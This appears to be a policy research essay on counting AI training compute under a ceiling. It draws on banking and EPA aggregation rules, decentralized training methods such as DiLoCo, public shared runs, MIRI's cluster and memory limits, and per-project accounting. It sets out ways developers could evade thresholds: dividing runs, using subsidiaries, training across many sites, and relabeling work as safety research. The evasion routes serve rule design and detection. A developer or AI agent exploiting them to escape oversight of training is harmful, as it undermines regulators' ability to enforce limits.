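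The comparison with nuclear tests fails because training can be spread over time. A 300-kiloton bomb has to release all its energy at once, so a country cannot test it by exploding two 150-kiloton bombs a week apart. A training run can resume after a week's pause, so adding up only the runs within a short window would miss most divided training. Seismic stations can also record a large explosion in another country, but no comparable instrument shows where one experiment ends and the next begins.

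### Intent and effect

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Two rules deal with customers who divide a large sum.

One rule for banks applies whatever the customer's motive. Under the section on *Aggregation* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. The regulation also counts all of a bank's domestic branches as one institution.

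The other rule requires proof of intent. *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, a section of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime to divide transactions "for the purpose of evading" a report, or to help someone else do so. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or up to ten if the offender also breaks another law or the conduct is part of a larger pattern of illegal activity.

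Suppose a customer deposits $6,000 in the morning and $6,000 in the afternoon. If the bank knows of both deposits, it must report them, even if the customer has never heard of the limit. If the customer instead deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday, neither day's total exceeds $10,000, so only the criminal rule can apply. A prosecutor would have to show that the customer wanted to avoid the report. A shop that deposits $9,000 every evening because that is what it took in that day breaks neither rule.

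Intent can be hard to prove. According to the Justice Department's *Sample Instruction*, the Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that prosecutors also had to show that the defendant knew dividing the transactions was illegal. Congress removed this requirement the same year. Intent might be even harder to prove in AI research, because researchers have so many ordinary reasons to divide work. An AI agent might also split a program into small runs without any person deciding to.

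A rule based on effect avoids these problems, but it works only if somebody can see all the pieces. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting*, a ruling by the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, considers a customer who gives $7,000 in cash to each of two agents of a money-transfer company on the same day. Neither agent knows about the other transaction, but the company knows about both. Two cloud providers that each host half of a developer's runs are in the same position as the agents, so the duty to add up the runs should fall mainly on the developer.

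A compute ceiling should presume that companies with the same owner are not independent, because a parent company can direct its subsidiaries' research and pass results between them within minutes. Their unrelated projects will still be counted separately if the rule also requires a link between the runs. By contrast, FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) presumes that separately incorporated businesses are independent even if they have the same owner. A bank can still add their transactions together if the businesses do not operate separately, for example because they share employees and premises.

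Banking law is a poor guide to the penalties. A bank that wrongly joins two deposits files an unnecessary form, while an inspector who wrongly joins two experiments stops lawful research. A bank customer who deliberately keeps deposits below $10,000 to avoid a report also commits a crime, but a researcher who deliberately designs a smaller experiment to stay below the ceiling is doing what the law requires. The law should therefore punish hiding a connection between runs, but not planning to stay under the limit.

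### Substantially related work

The closest comparison comes from air-pollution permits, because one of the main disputes was about a research center. In the United States, a large factory needs a demanding permit before making a change that would increase its emissions by more than a set amount. Smaller changes need a simpler permit or none. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore has to decide when several small changes count as one large change.

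*Applicability of New Source Review Circumvention Guidance to 3M*, written by EPA official John Rasnic in 1993, examined a 3M research center in Minnesota that had received 12 minor permits in 18 months. 3M said that independent divisions had funded the projects and that each was viable by itself. Rasnic replied that a certain amount of new research was predictable at such a center, and that 3M "should not benefit from the absence of a plant-wide production plan". He recommended adding up the emissions increases over each planning period, whether or not the company had meant to avoid the rules, and suggested a cap for the whole plant. The equivalent for computing would be a compute budget for the whole organization instead of a per-experiment ceiling.

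The EPA later chose a narrower test. It published its new interpretation in 2009, proposed to revoke it in 2010, and put it into effect through *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2018). Changes now count together if they are "substantially related". Signs of this include that they are technically or economically connected, that they were planned together, or that one would lose much of its benefit without the other. Sharing the plant's "overall basic purpose" isn't enough. The EPA feared that this phrase could connect almost any two activities at a company, since all of them help it make a profit.

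The EPA never treats two changes as one project because of timing alone, but it presumes that changes three or more years apart are unrelated. Evidence that the company planned a project in phases can overcome this presumption. The agency justified the three-year period partly by noting that electric utilities plan major turbine shutdowns every four to five years. The period runs from the date of the permit or, if there is none, from the start of construction. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Proposes Revisions to New Source Review Permit Regulations* (2026) reports that the EPA now wants to revise its definitions of when construction begins.

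Three years would be too long for AI research, where the example team could finish its whole program in 46 days. The EPA's test of substance is more useful. The EPA checks whether one change to a factory depends on another, and an inspector can similarly check whether a sweep would have been worth doing without the larger runs that followed.

But the test requires judgment. The EPA concluded that no clear-cut rule would work for every plant, and it let states with approved programs keep their own interpretations. The same set of changes could therefore count as one project in one state and two in another. The judgment is harder for computing because a research team may change its plan every week as results come in and can rent machines anywhere, whereas a factory leaves evidence such as construction sites and loan applications.

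The agency also considered the opposite trick, in which a company groups unrelated changes so that a reduction in one offsets an increase in another. Companies could try something similar under a compute ceiling that exempts exact repeats, so inspectors have to look for runs that were falsely grouped as well as runs that were falsely divided.

### Existing clauses on divided AI work

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues deals with divided runs mainly by restricting hardware. People may keep fewer than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside monitored facilities, but the chips must not be networked into larger clusters, used for prohibited training or "rotated among sites to defeat monitoring". Governments also must not break up a larger cluster to escape the rules. These clauses make chips harder to hide, but they don't provide for adding up the FLOP of separate runs on chips that stay in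 one place.

Another clause in the draft restricts research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds", but it gives no rule for counting a run that someone has divided. The word "specifically" is also open to dispute, because a method that makes runs easier to divide may have ordinary technical advantages too. The version of the article at If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies lacks this clause but restricts methods optimized for widely available or consumer hardware, a property an inspector can judge without knowing the inventor's motive.

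The draft also covers research that crosses borders. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. If the research is banned, each of the three governments would have to prevent the part that takes place in its country. But this provision depends on the subject of the research, so it would not count three permitted experiments as one when their total compute exceeds the ceiling.

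*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* comes closer to giving a rule for adding up runs. Casper, Bailey and Schreier count all the compute that a developer and its formal partners use on a project. They leave crowdsourced projects, in which many people contribute to one model, to more detailed standards. They also accept that some cases will remain unclear, because a company's basic research may later help several models.

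### A model rule

The draft below combines the banking rule's phrase about acting for another person with the EPA's test of substantial relation. It assumes the law already counts lineage compute and exempts exact repeats.

1. *Runs count as one experiment if the same person is responsible for them and they are substantially related.*
2. *Companies under common control count as one person. So do people who agree to coordinate their runs, and anyone who carries out runs on another's behalf, as far as those runs are concerned.*
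3. *Runs are substantially related if the person planned them together to produce one model or answer one question, or if one would have had little value without the other. Using a finished result from an earlier study does not by itself make a new run related.*
4. *If a run starts within 90 days of the end of another and concerns the same model or method, the developer must show that they are separate. If more than a year passes between them, the inspector must show that they are related.*
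5. *Job names, accounts, locations and motives do not affect the count.*
6. *Anyone who hides a connection between runs to avoid this count commits an offense.*
7. *A developer may request a binding decision before starting a run.*

The periods in the fourth clause are guesses, since no study has established the right ones. Ninety days would cover the example team's program and the ten-week project run by an AI agent. Between 90 days and a year, there is no presumption in favor of either side.

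If the example team planned all three stages from the start, its runs count together. If the five seeds qualify as exact repeats, they count as one run, and the total is 1.68 × 10^22 FLOP. The sweep and the seeds use 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP, which leaves only 4 × 10^20 under the ceiling for the continuation. The run that takes the total over the ceiling breaks the law, but the earlier stages remain lawful.

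### Three cases

The table applies the rule to three invented cases. Every run trains a new model from random weights.

| Case | Compute | Total | Same person | Substantially related | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group's follow-up studies | 6, 5 and 7 × 10^21 | 1.8 × 10^22 | Yes | No | Separate and allowed |
| Two university groups | 8 and 7 × 10^21 | 1.5 × 10^22 | No | Not needed | Separate and allowed |
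| Three subsidiaries | 9 × 10^21 each | 2.7 × 10^22 | Yes | Yes | Joined and forbidden |

In the follow-up studies example, a group tests a training method and publishes its results. A reader asks whether the method also works on long documents, so the group starts a second study five months after the first. A third study, on computer code, follows 14 months after the second. The three studies count separately because each answers its own question and the group had not planned the later ones when it did the first. This holds even though the same people did all the work and each study built on the last.

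The result could change if the group had planned all three studies as stages of one test. This could discourage planning, because a group that plans carefully may be allowed less compute than one that decides on each study as it goes. Rasnic wanted to deny 3M that same advantage. The model rule reduces the problem by combining planned runs only when they serve one model or one question, so listing three independent questions in a grant proposal would not make them one experiment.

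The two university groups have no agreement. One publishes a method, and the other reads the paper and tests a variation. Citing someone's work is not coordination, so their runs stay separate even if they build on each other's papers for years. If the second group instead continued training the first group's published model, the lineage clause would count 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP and forbid the run, even without the aggregation rule.

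The groups would count as one person if they agreed to divide a set of tests between them, even without a written contract. Each would then need to know how much compute the other had used. A fair law would follow the banking rule and penalize a group only for runs it knew about or would have discovered through reasonable inquiries.

Some cooperation would still escape the ceiling. Two groups that never speak might each publish partial results, expecting the other to take the next step. Together they could learn as much as one group running a single large program. Counting their work as one experiment would make each group responsible for strangers' experiments and give both a reason to stop publishing.

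In the third case, a parent company compares three training methods to find the best one, giving one method to each of three subsidiaries. Each subsidiary has its own researchers and cloud account. The runs count together because the company controls all three subsidiaries and planned the runs to answer one question. An inspector doesn't have to prove that the company divided the work to avoid the ceiling, and the company can't defend itself by showing that it had tax reasons for using subsidiaries. If the company had declared the plan in advance, the authority could have stopped the second run before it started, and nobody would have committed an offense. A fourth subsidiary that trains a speech recognition system for its own customers would not be part of the experiment.

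### Wrongly joined and wrongly separated runs

Large companies are especially likely to have separate runs wrongly joined. Two of their teams might test similar methods in the same month without knowing about each other. Under the model rule, the company would have to show that the teams worked independently, which could be difficult if neither had written down its plans. The company might respond by requiring central approval for every experiment. That would slow research, and the burden would depend more on a company's size and record-keeping than on the danger of its work.

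Runs are most likely to be wrongly counted as separate experiments when the plan connecting them exists only in conversation. Three runs of just under 10^22 FLOP each could then pass as three experiments, although together they use nearly three times the ceiling. The harm is limited if the runs only compare methods, because the lineage and merger rules still stop the developer from combining them into one larger model. It is more serious if the ceiling is meant to prevent the discovery of better methods, since comparing runs may reveal them.

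Inspectors will wrongly join more runs if the burden is always on developers to prove that their runs are separate, and will miss more divided work if inspectors always have to prove a connection. Drafters who expect inspectors to miss some experiments divided into three could set the ceiling at a third of the level that worries them, though this would also restrict researchers who never divide anything. A higher limit for groups, like the one in the 1976 nuclear treaty, would reduce the harm done by wrongly joining runs.

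Early decisions would prevent some mistakes of both kinds. The EPA found its older policy hard to follow because it consisted of letters about particular plants, many written after the work had been done. If an authority decided cases before the runs began and published its reasons without revealing research secrets, other laboratories could use those reasons to plan their own runs.

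## Counting one run spread across many sites

In decentralized training, machines at several sites train one model together and exchange updates over ordinary networks. This is a single run, unlike the separate runs that an aggregation rule combines. But each site performs only part of it, and each site's records may look like those of a small experiment.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that spread a run over several of their own data centers from communities that pool machines over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a corporate example, a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. The total FLOP is calculated the same way in both cases, but in a community run it is harder to say who must calculate it.

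### Why training usually stays in one place

A large run uses many copies of the model. Each copy processes a different part of the next batch of text and computes a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction in which each parameter should move. The copies then average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, which keeps them identical. Chips exchange these updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

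A gradient has about as many numbers as the model has parameters, so a slow connection makes exchanging it impractical. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, on a home connection that uploads 60 million bits per second. Exchanging one 32-bit gradient would take about 8 days. At that rate, the roughly 235,000 updates in the model's training would take about 5,000 years. Inside a data center, servers exchange tens of gigabytes per second, and chips within one server exchange hundreds (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026).

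### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, made the exchanges much rarer. Their method, whose name stands for Distributed Low-Communication training, works in rounds:

1. Every site starts the round with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own share of the data for a few hundred steps, without contacting the others. The copies drift apart.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones and sends the difference. With k sites, whose new weights are θ₁ to θₖ, the average difference is

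Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + … + (θ − θₖ)] / k

4. An "outer" update uses Δ to change the shared weights. It also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, a technique called momentum.
5. All the sites receive the new shared weights and start the next round.

In the main experiment, eight sites trained a model with 150 million parameters and exchanged updates once every 500 steps. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 15.02. Ordinary training with the same compute and data reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as often. A single site with an eighth of the compute reached 16.23.

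DiLoCo reduces communication but not computation. By the usual formula, each of the eight sites in this experiment used about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, for a total of 2.4 × 10^20. Adding sites brings diminishing returns. With 64 sites and eight times as much compute, perplexity fell only from 15.02 to 14.96.

### Later methods and their cost

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a method that sends the weights in portions while training continues, so the sites spend less time waiting. The method also shortens each number it sends to 4 bits. Epoch AI estimates the combined reduction in bandwidth at about a hundredfold compared with ordinary training.

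SparseLoCo, another successor, sends only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096 and keeps the rest for later rounds. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) no longer requires all sites to return to identical weights after each round, as long as the differences stay small. Pluralis Research, the company behind Agora, divides the model itself, so each machine holds only a few layers and every piece of text passes through a chain of machines.

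These methods usually need more FLOP than training in one data center to produce an equally good model. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) measured this inefficiency for DiLoCo. Epoch AI interprets the results to mean that going from one site to eight does as much harm as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in sites has the same effect, a run on 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as an equivalent run at one site. Nobody has tested this at such a scale.

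A developer might therefore ask for a discount, arguing that 10^22 FLOP spread over many sites achieves less than 10^22 FLOP in one building. The rule should not allow one, because the discount would rest on an extrapolation and drafters would have to revise it whenever somebody improved the method for training across sites.

### Adding the sites together

A run's total doesn't depend on where the chips are. If k sites use C₁ to Cₖ FLOP,

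Run total = C₁ + … + Cₖ

For a dense transformer that every site trains in full, this equals 6 × parameters × the tokens processed at all the sites together.

Suppose the example team trains a model with 3 billion parameters at five universities, using DiLoCo, and each university processes 150 billion tokens. The outcome depends on what the ceiling applies to:

| The ceiling applies to | Largest count | Result |
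|---|---|---|
| Each building | 2.7 × 10^21 | Allowed |
| Each cluster with fast internal links | 2.7 × 10^21 | Allowed |
| Each run | 1.35 × 10^22 | Forbidden |

A rule about buildings or clusters misses this run completely, even if every university reports its own figures honestly.

Exchanging updates less often shouldn't lower the team's count. Douillard and colleagues point out that with a single round and the simplest outer update, DiLoCo averages separately trained weights. The rule for merged models already counts such an average as the sum of its parts, so the total is the same whether the sites exchange updates once or at every step.

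The wording of the law can still cause trouble. Between exchanges, the five universities hold five different sets of parameters, and under the MIRI draft's phrase "an AI's parameters" a lawyer could argue that they are training five AIs. Under Factored Gossip DiLoCo the sets might never match exactly, and in a Pluralis run no machine holds a complete model. A drafter can settle the point in one sentence:

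*Copies or parts of a model that exchange updates during training belong to one run, wherever they are and whether or not their weights are ever identical.*

### The largest public runs

Several groups have trained models over the internet in public. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, and Nous Research trained Consilience on its Psyche network. Both groups admitted only approved participants. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger run that anyone with enough hardware could join. The newest model is Pluralis-8B, which Avraham and colleagues trained on Agora between May 14 and June 23, 2026, mostly on consumer graphics cards.

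| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 sites with 112 H100s | 82 percent of the time spent computing |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants | – |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70, about 17 at a time | 94.5 percent of the time spent computing |
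| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 330 outside machines, about 60 at a time | 63 percent of a central cluster's output per unit of chip capacity |

The Pluralis-8B figure was measured, and the other totals were calculated from the formula. The details of INTELLECT-1 and Consilience come from Lidin and colleagues, who compare those runs with their own.

The efficiency figures measure different things. Covenant-72B's figure of 94.5 percent is the share of time spent computing, since each round had 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication. Pluralis compared the number of tokens processed with the combined peak speed of all the chips. Neither figure includes any loss in how much the model learns from each token. That loss seems modest for Covenant-72B, which scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6 after training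 on almost twice as many tokens.

All four runs exceed the example ceiling of 10^22 FLOP, Covenant-72B by a factor of nearly 50, but the average participant did not. Covenant-72B had at least 70 participants, so the average was at most 6.8 × 10^21 FLOP per participant. Dividing Pluralis-8B's total by the number of outside machines gives less than 10^20 FLOP per machine, and the true average is lower because Pluralis's own machines did part of the work.

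Pluralis-8B also shows that an inspector who counts chips and hours can greatly overestimate a run's compute. The published throughput and efficiency imply that the pooled chips had a combined peak speed of about 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, equal to 41 H100s. At half that speed, they would have performed 7 × 10^22 FLOP in 40 days. The measured total was less than half of this, which implies a utilization of about 22 percent.

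### How far such runs can grow

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as Grok 4. Their compute had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI doubts that they will continue for that long, mainly because the projects would have to gather so many chips. It looked to other shared computing projects for a plausible upper limit. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins on their own computers, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. A training run at that speed would reach about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, similar to GPT-4. The machines that run Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of 3 × 10^27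 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that decentralized training could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but probably won't reach the frontier this decade.

Epoch AI puts the network behind Covenant-72B at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 300 times less than a frontier data center, but this figure looks too high. The batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues report imply only about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s for the updates that entered the model, which would be more than 4,000 times less than a frontier data center.

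If the ceiling on experiments is low, it hardly matters how far multi-site training runs are from the frontier. Even at the lower speed, the Covenant-72B network would perform 10^22 FLOP in less than two days.

### Duplicated and rejected work

Shared runs discard some of their computation by design. In Covenant-72B, a validator program scored the participants' updates every round and chose which ones to merge. It checked whether each update improved the model's predictions and looked for signs of copying from another participant. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and 16.9 had theirs merged. If every participant did the same amount of work and the 1.1 trillion tokens include only merged updates, the run used about 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP in total, compared with 4.8 × 10^23 for the merged updates alone.

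The compute used for rejected updates should count toward the ceiling. Choosing the best updates improves the model, much as choosing the best trials does in population-based training. The organizers also kept more participants active than they needed so they could replace anyone who left. A copied update adds nothing to the total, because no chip computed it again.

The count should exclude only work that the run's organizers did not assign. If every submission counted, an opponent could push a lawful run over the ceiling by flooding it with unwanted work. In Covenant-72B, each participant received its own share of the data, so the organizers could tell assigned work from other submissions.

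Agora has another kind of unmerged work. A machine that joins late receives weights for 400 steps without training, then processes real text for 100 steps to prepare its optimizer. During those 100 steps, the run excludes the machine's weights from the average and its samples from the official count. Across 669 arrivals, this unmerged work comes to about 2 percent of the steps that outside machines performed.

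Repeated calculation makes a bigger difference. To save memory, machines in Agora discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. This adds 2 operations per parameter per token to the usual 6. For Pluralis-8B, the formula gives 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP without the repetition and 3.4 × 10^22 with it, and the measured total lies between the two. Counting the repetition would raise a run from 8 × 10^21 FLOP to almost 1.07 × 10^22, which is over the ceiling.

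For shared runs, the formula that leaves out repeated calculations is the better choice. The organizer knows the number of parameters and can track the tokens, but cannot reliably measure what strangers' chips are doing. Repeating a calculation to save memory also adds nothing to what the model learns. However, the formula should include every token the run assigned, even if the resulting update was rejected or the machine was still warming up.

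### Participants who join and leave

A change of participants should not start a new run. Pluralis-8B had 669 arrivals and 607 departures in 40 days. If each had started a new run, a model that used three times the compute ceiling would have counted as more than a thousand small experiments, averaging about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP each. Work by participants who later left still counts, because its effects remain in the weights.

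The count also doesn't require a complete list of participants. Lidin and colleagues can say only that at least 70 took part, because they counted blockchain identity numbers, which can change owners. The run's total compute depends on parameters and tokens, so uncertainty about who took part doesn't affect it.

Changing participation makes the total hard to predict. Lidin and colleagues had to extend their training schedule when fewer people took part than planned. Avraham and colleagues scheduled 154,900 steps, which would have taken about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, but stopped after 60,000. An authority that approves a shared run in advance should set a maximum number of tokens and require a running count, because the estimate may be wrong by a factor of two or more.

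### Reinforcement learning with samples from elsewhere

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The machines that generate the attempts can be far from those that update the weights. The generating machines receive a recent version of the model and send back text.

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 worked this way. It used more than 800 machines to generate attempts for further training of QwQ-32B, an existing 32-billion-parameter model. According to Epoch AI, generation used four times as much compute as training. If the example team had the same ratio and used 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP for the weight updates, generating the attempts would take another 10^22 FLOP, and the total of 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP would exceed the ceiling.

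All of this should count as one run, for the same reason that self-play games do, even if the attempts come from a version of the model a few steps old. INTELLECT-2 also discarded groups of attempts that were useless for training, such as those in which every attempt scored the same. These should count too, as discarded samples do under the European Commission's rule.

An inspector who visits only the sites that generate attempts will find machines that run a model but never train one. Estimating FLOP from chip-hours at those sites will also give too high a figure if the inspector assumes a normal training utilization. A chip generating text is kept busy moving data in and out of memory, so it performs fewer operations per hour than it would in training. The inspector can avoid this overestimate by counting the tokens generated and multiplying by about 2 operations per parameter for each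 token.

### Who answers for a shared run

The public runs look more centrally controlled on closer inspection. Avraham and colleagues write that Pluralis-8B "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". Pluralis's machines handled the beginning and end of the model and did all the averaging. A central service controlled who could join, limited outside machines to about 60 at a time, and could exclude a participant by not renewing its credentials. Of the 612 clients that requested to join, 404 never got in. Covenant-72B let anyone apply, but its developers chose the data, capped the number of updates merged in each round, and changed the learning rate when progress slowed.

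In both runs, somebody could have calculated the total and stopped in time, and the duty should fall on them. An owner of one graphics card can't check what hundreds of others are doing. But if a public dashboard shows that the run has passed the ceiling, that owner has no excuse for carrying on. A clause might say:

*Whoever sets the training program of a shared run, admits its participants or selects their updates must count the whole run and stop it before it exceeds the ceiling. Anyone else who takes part must stop once they know, or could easily find out, that it has done so.*

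If several organizations run a project together, each is responsible for the project's total compute, in line with the aggregation rule for people who coordinate their work.

The difficult case is a run that nobody controls after it starts. Pluralis hopes to eventually build a system that needs no central coordination. Someone would still have to choose the model and launch the program, and the law could require that person to build in a maximum number of tokens. If the participants then removed the limit, they would be setting the training program, so responsibility would pass to them.

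### The 16-chip cluster limit

The MIRI draft's limit on unmonitored chips helps inspectors find runs. Scher and colleagues set it at 15,840 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the combined peak speed of 16 H100s. Any set of chips above this limit is a "covered chip cluster", which the owner must register. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in one place, if the connections between their servers exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together".

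The chip limit supports the FLOP limits by making large unmonitored runs slow. To work out how slow, Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization, which they call "realistic but optimistic". The table adds the results for 16-bit arithmetic and for a single chip:

| Total | 16 H100s, 8-bit | 16 H100s, 16-bit | One H100, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 7.3 days | 14.6 days | 117 days |
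| 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 4 years | 32 years |

Scher and colleagues accept that unmonitored chips could reach the lower level, because they mainly want to keep the banned level out of practical reach. They add that the limit might have to fall, for example to eight H100s.

The same cluster limit would do little to enforce a ceiling of 10^22 FLOP on experiments. One H100 could exceed that ceiling in four months, and no practical limit on cluster size would prevent it, so inspectors would have to rely on counting runs.

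The three conditions apply differently to the public runs. Each Covenant-72B participant needed at least eight B200s, Nvidia chips more than twice as fast as an H100, so each would have had to register even if it had trained alone. Each machine in Pluralis-8B had a single graphics chip. Half of the outside machines had download speeds below about 0.7 gigabits per second, and the outside machines would have counted as a cluster only under the condition about performing workloads together. Together with Pluralis's own machines, they had two and a half times the permitted capacity.

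### The 2026 memory limit

That condition forbids an unregistered network, but an inspector who finds one small group of chips may not be able to tell that it belongs to a larger run. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 9, 2026) calls this a loophole. It amends the definition to also cover any cluster whose chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each.

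The amendment matters for chips that have more memory relative to their speed than an H100. The original definition limited only the combined speed of the chips at a site, so a site with such chips may now reach the memory limit first. The outside machines in Pluralis-8B had about 3,100 gigabytes of combined memory toward the end of the run, so as a single cluster they would have exceeded the memory limit as well.

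To test the change, MIRI's researcher reviewed the literature on distributed training and built a simulator. It extrapolates to larger networks from the losses measured in published experiments when training was spread over more machines. In the simulations, the memory limit nearly doubled the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware, and the network needed five times as many sites. MIRI expects that such an operation would need tens of thousands of sites, each with technicians who might report it. It also expects that inspections or the initial search for existing chips could expose the operation.

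These results concern frontier-scale training and depend on extrapolating to networks much larger than any that researchers have tested. The post summarizes a report that MIRI then described as forthcoming, and it omits the simulator's equations and error margins. The claim that more sites make a network easier to detect is plausible without them, but the doubling in cost and the fivefold increase in sites are provisional.

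## Counting by run, by project or by organization over time

A ceiling on each run's compute doesn't limit how many runs a laboratory does. A law meant to slow research may therefore need to limit compute by project, counting all the compute that goes into one piece of research, or by organization, counting all the compute one laboratory uses on experiments in a stated period.

The table gives the example team's count under each unit. The last row assumes a laboratory that completes 30 such projects in a year.

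| Unit | What counts | FLOP | Compared with 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | The largest single run | 7.2 × 10^21 | Below |
| Run with its lineage | The continuation and its starting seed | 1.08 × 10^22 | 8 percent over |
| Project | All 46 runs | 3.12 × 10^22 | More than three times |
| Organization | 30 projects in one year | 9.36 × 10^23 | Almost 94 times |

Each unit needs its own limit, since nobody would set a laboratory's yearly limit at 10^22 FLOP. Limits of 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP for a run with its lineage, 3.2 × 10^22 for a project and 10^24 for a year are each just high enough to allow everything in the table, but they would have different effects if the laboratory changed its plans. Under the yearly limit alone, it could cancel all 30 projects and train one model with 10^24 FLOP, about 90 times the run limit. Under the run limit alone, it could do 300 projects the next year. The project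 limit alone would allow single runs of up to 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP and any number of projects.

| | Run | Project | Organization over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | The size of one training process or model | The compute behind one result | The total amount of research |
| Leaves free | The number of runs | The number of projects | The size of any one run |
| Ways to game it | Dividing a run into pieces | Renaming projects, or moving work into "basic research" | Founding new companies, or timing work around the end of the period |
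| Cost to honest researchers | They can't test ideas at larger scale | Repeats and failed trials use up the allowance | Teams compete for a shared allowance |
| What an inspector must know | Each run's compute and starting weights | The purpose of each run | Who controls each run, and which work is experimental |

The project is the hardest of the three units to apply because it depends on purpose, which is a matter of judgment, while compute and starting weights can be checked in a laboratory's records.

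### Counting everything a project used

The most complete scheme for counting by project is in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. Casper, Bailey and Schreier wrote it for laws about models, so their "project" is the development of one model. Their main principle is that developers should count all the compute they actually use. They describe three kinds of work that a narrower count could miss:

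- Work that is not needed in theory. Some training methods randomly switch off parts of a network, for example, and the chips then multiply many numbers by zero.
- Work outside the model's own training, such as preparing data.
- Work that does not lead to the final model, such as evaluations and rejected versions.

By this principle, the example team's project comes to 3.12 × 10^22 FLOP plus whatever its evaluations used.

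Counting everything also settles whether repeated training should count twice, a question Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) raise in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Training runs routinely fail and restart from an earlier checkpoint. Suppose the team's continuation crashes after 300 billion tokens and resumes from a copy saved at 250 billion. The chips process 50 billion tokens twice, which adds 9 × 10^20 FLOP. A project count includes this extra compute because the team used it, while a lineage count leaves it out because the finished weights don't descend from the lost training.

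Casper, Bailey and Schreier would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from training data or testing for national security risks. Developers would have to justify each exemption in a form that auditors can check. The line is still hard to draw because developers can present ordinary capabilities work as safety work. Under a law about models, a wrongly granted exemption usually removes only a small part of one model's compute count, but under a ceiling on research, a laboratory could escape the limit entirely by labeling a whole project as safety research. A separate, larger allowance for safety work would be less risky than an exemption.

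The scheme depends on an itemized report in which the developer would give the compute for each activity, explain any estimates, and justify anything it left out. The example team would list its sweep, seeds, continuation and evaluations separately, along with any data it bought. Casper, Bailey and Schreier compare this with the accounts that companies file with financial regulators. Such reports help the authority spot problems, and companies take more care when they know somebody will read the figures.

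They also recommend separate limits on cost and compute, because a developer could stay under a single limit by switching between human-written and model-generated text. Human-written text is expensive but uses no compute, while model-generated text is cheap but uses a lot. They recommend that regulators review the thresholds regularly, for example every three or six months.

### Shared research and renamed projects

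Casper, Bailey and Schreier treat basic research as a gray area and rely on itemized reports to show how a developer has counted it. A per-project limit needs a clearer rule for counting basic research, because most projects in a laboratory draw on earlier ones.

Suppose the project limit is 4 × 10^22 FLOP. A laboratory uses 10^22 FLOP to study optimizers in general. Four later projects use the results, and each is the size of the example team's project.

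| Treatment of the study | Count for each later project | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Counts in full toward every project | 4.12 × 10^22 | Forbidden |
| Divided among the four projects | 3.37 × 10^22 | Allowed |
| Counts as a project of its own | 3.12 × 10^22 | Allowed |

Counting the study in full toward every later project is the strictest treatment, but it would gradually stop all research. After ten such studies, every new project would start with 10^23 FLOP already counted against it. Dividing the study has the same problem as dividing a checkpoint's compute, because each project's share depends on how many others follow. The best choice is to treat the study as a project with its own limit. A laboratory could then lower a project's total by relabeling part of it as basic research. If the example team did this with its sweep, its project would fall to 2.52 × 10^22 FLOP. Under the aggregation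 rule's substantial-relation test, however, the sweep would still count toward the project, because it had little value without the larger runs.

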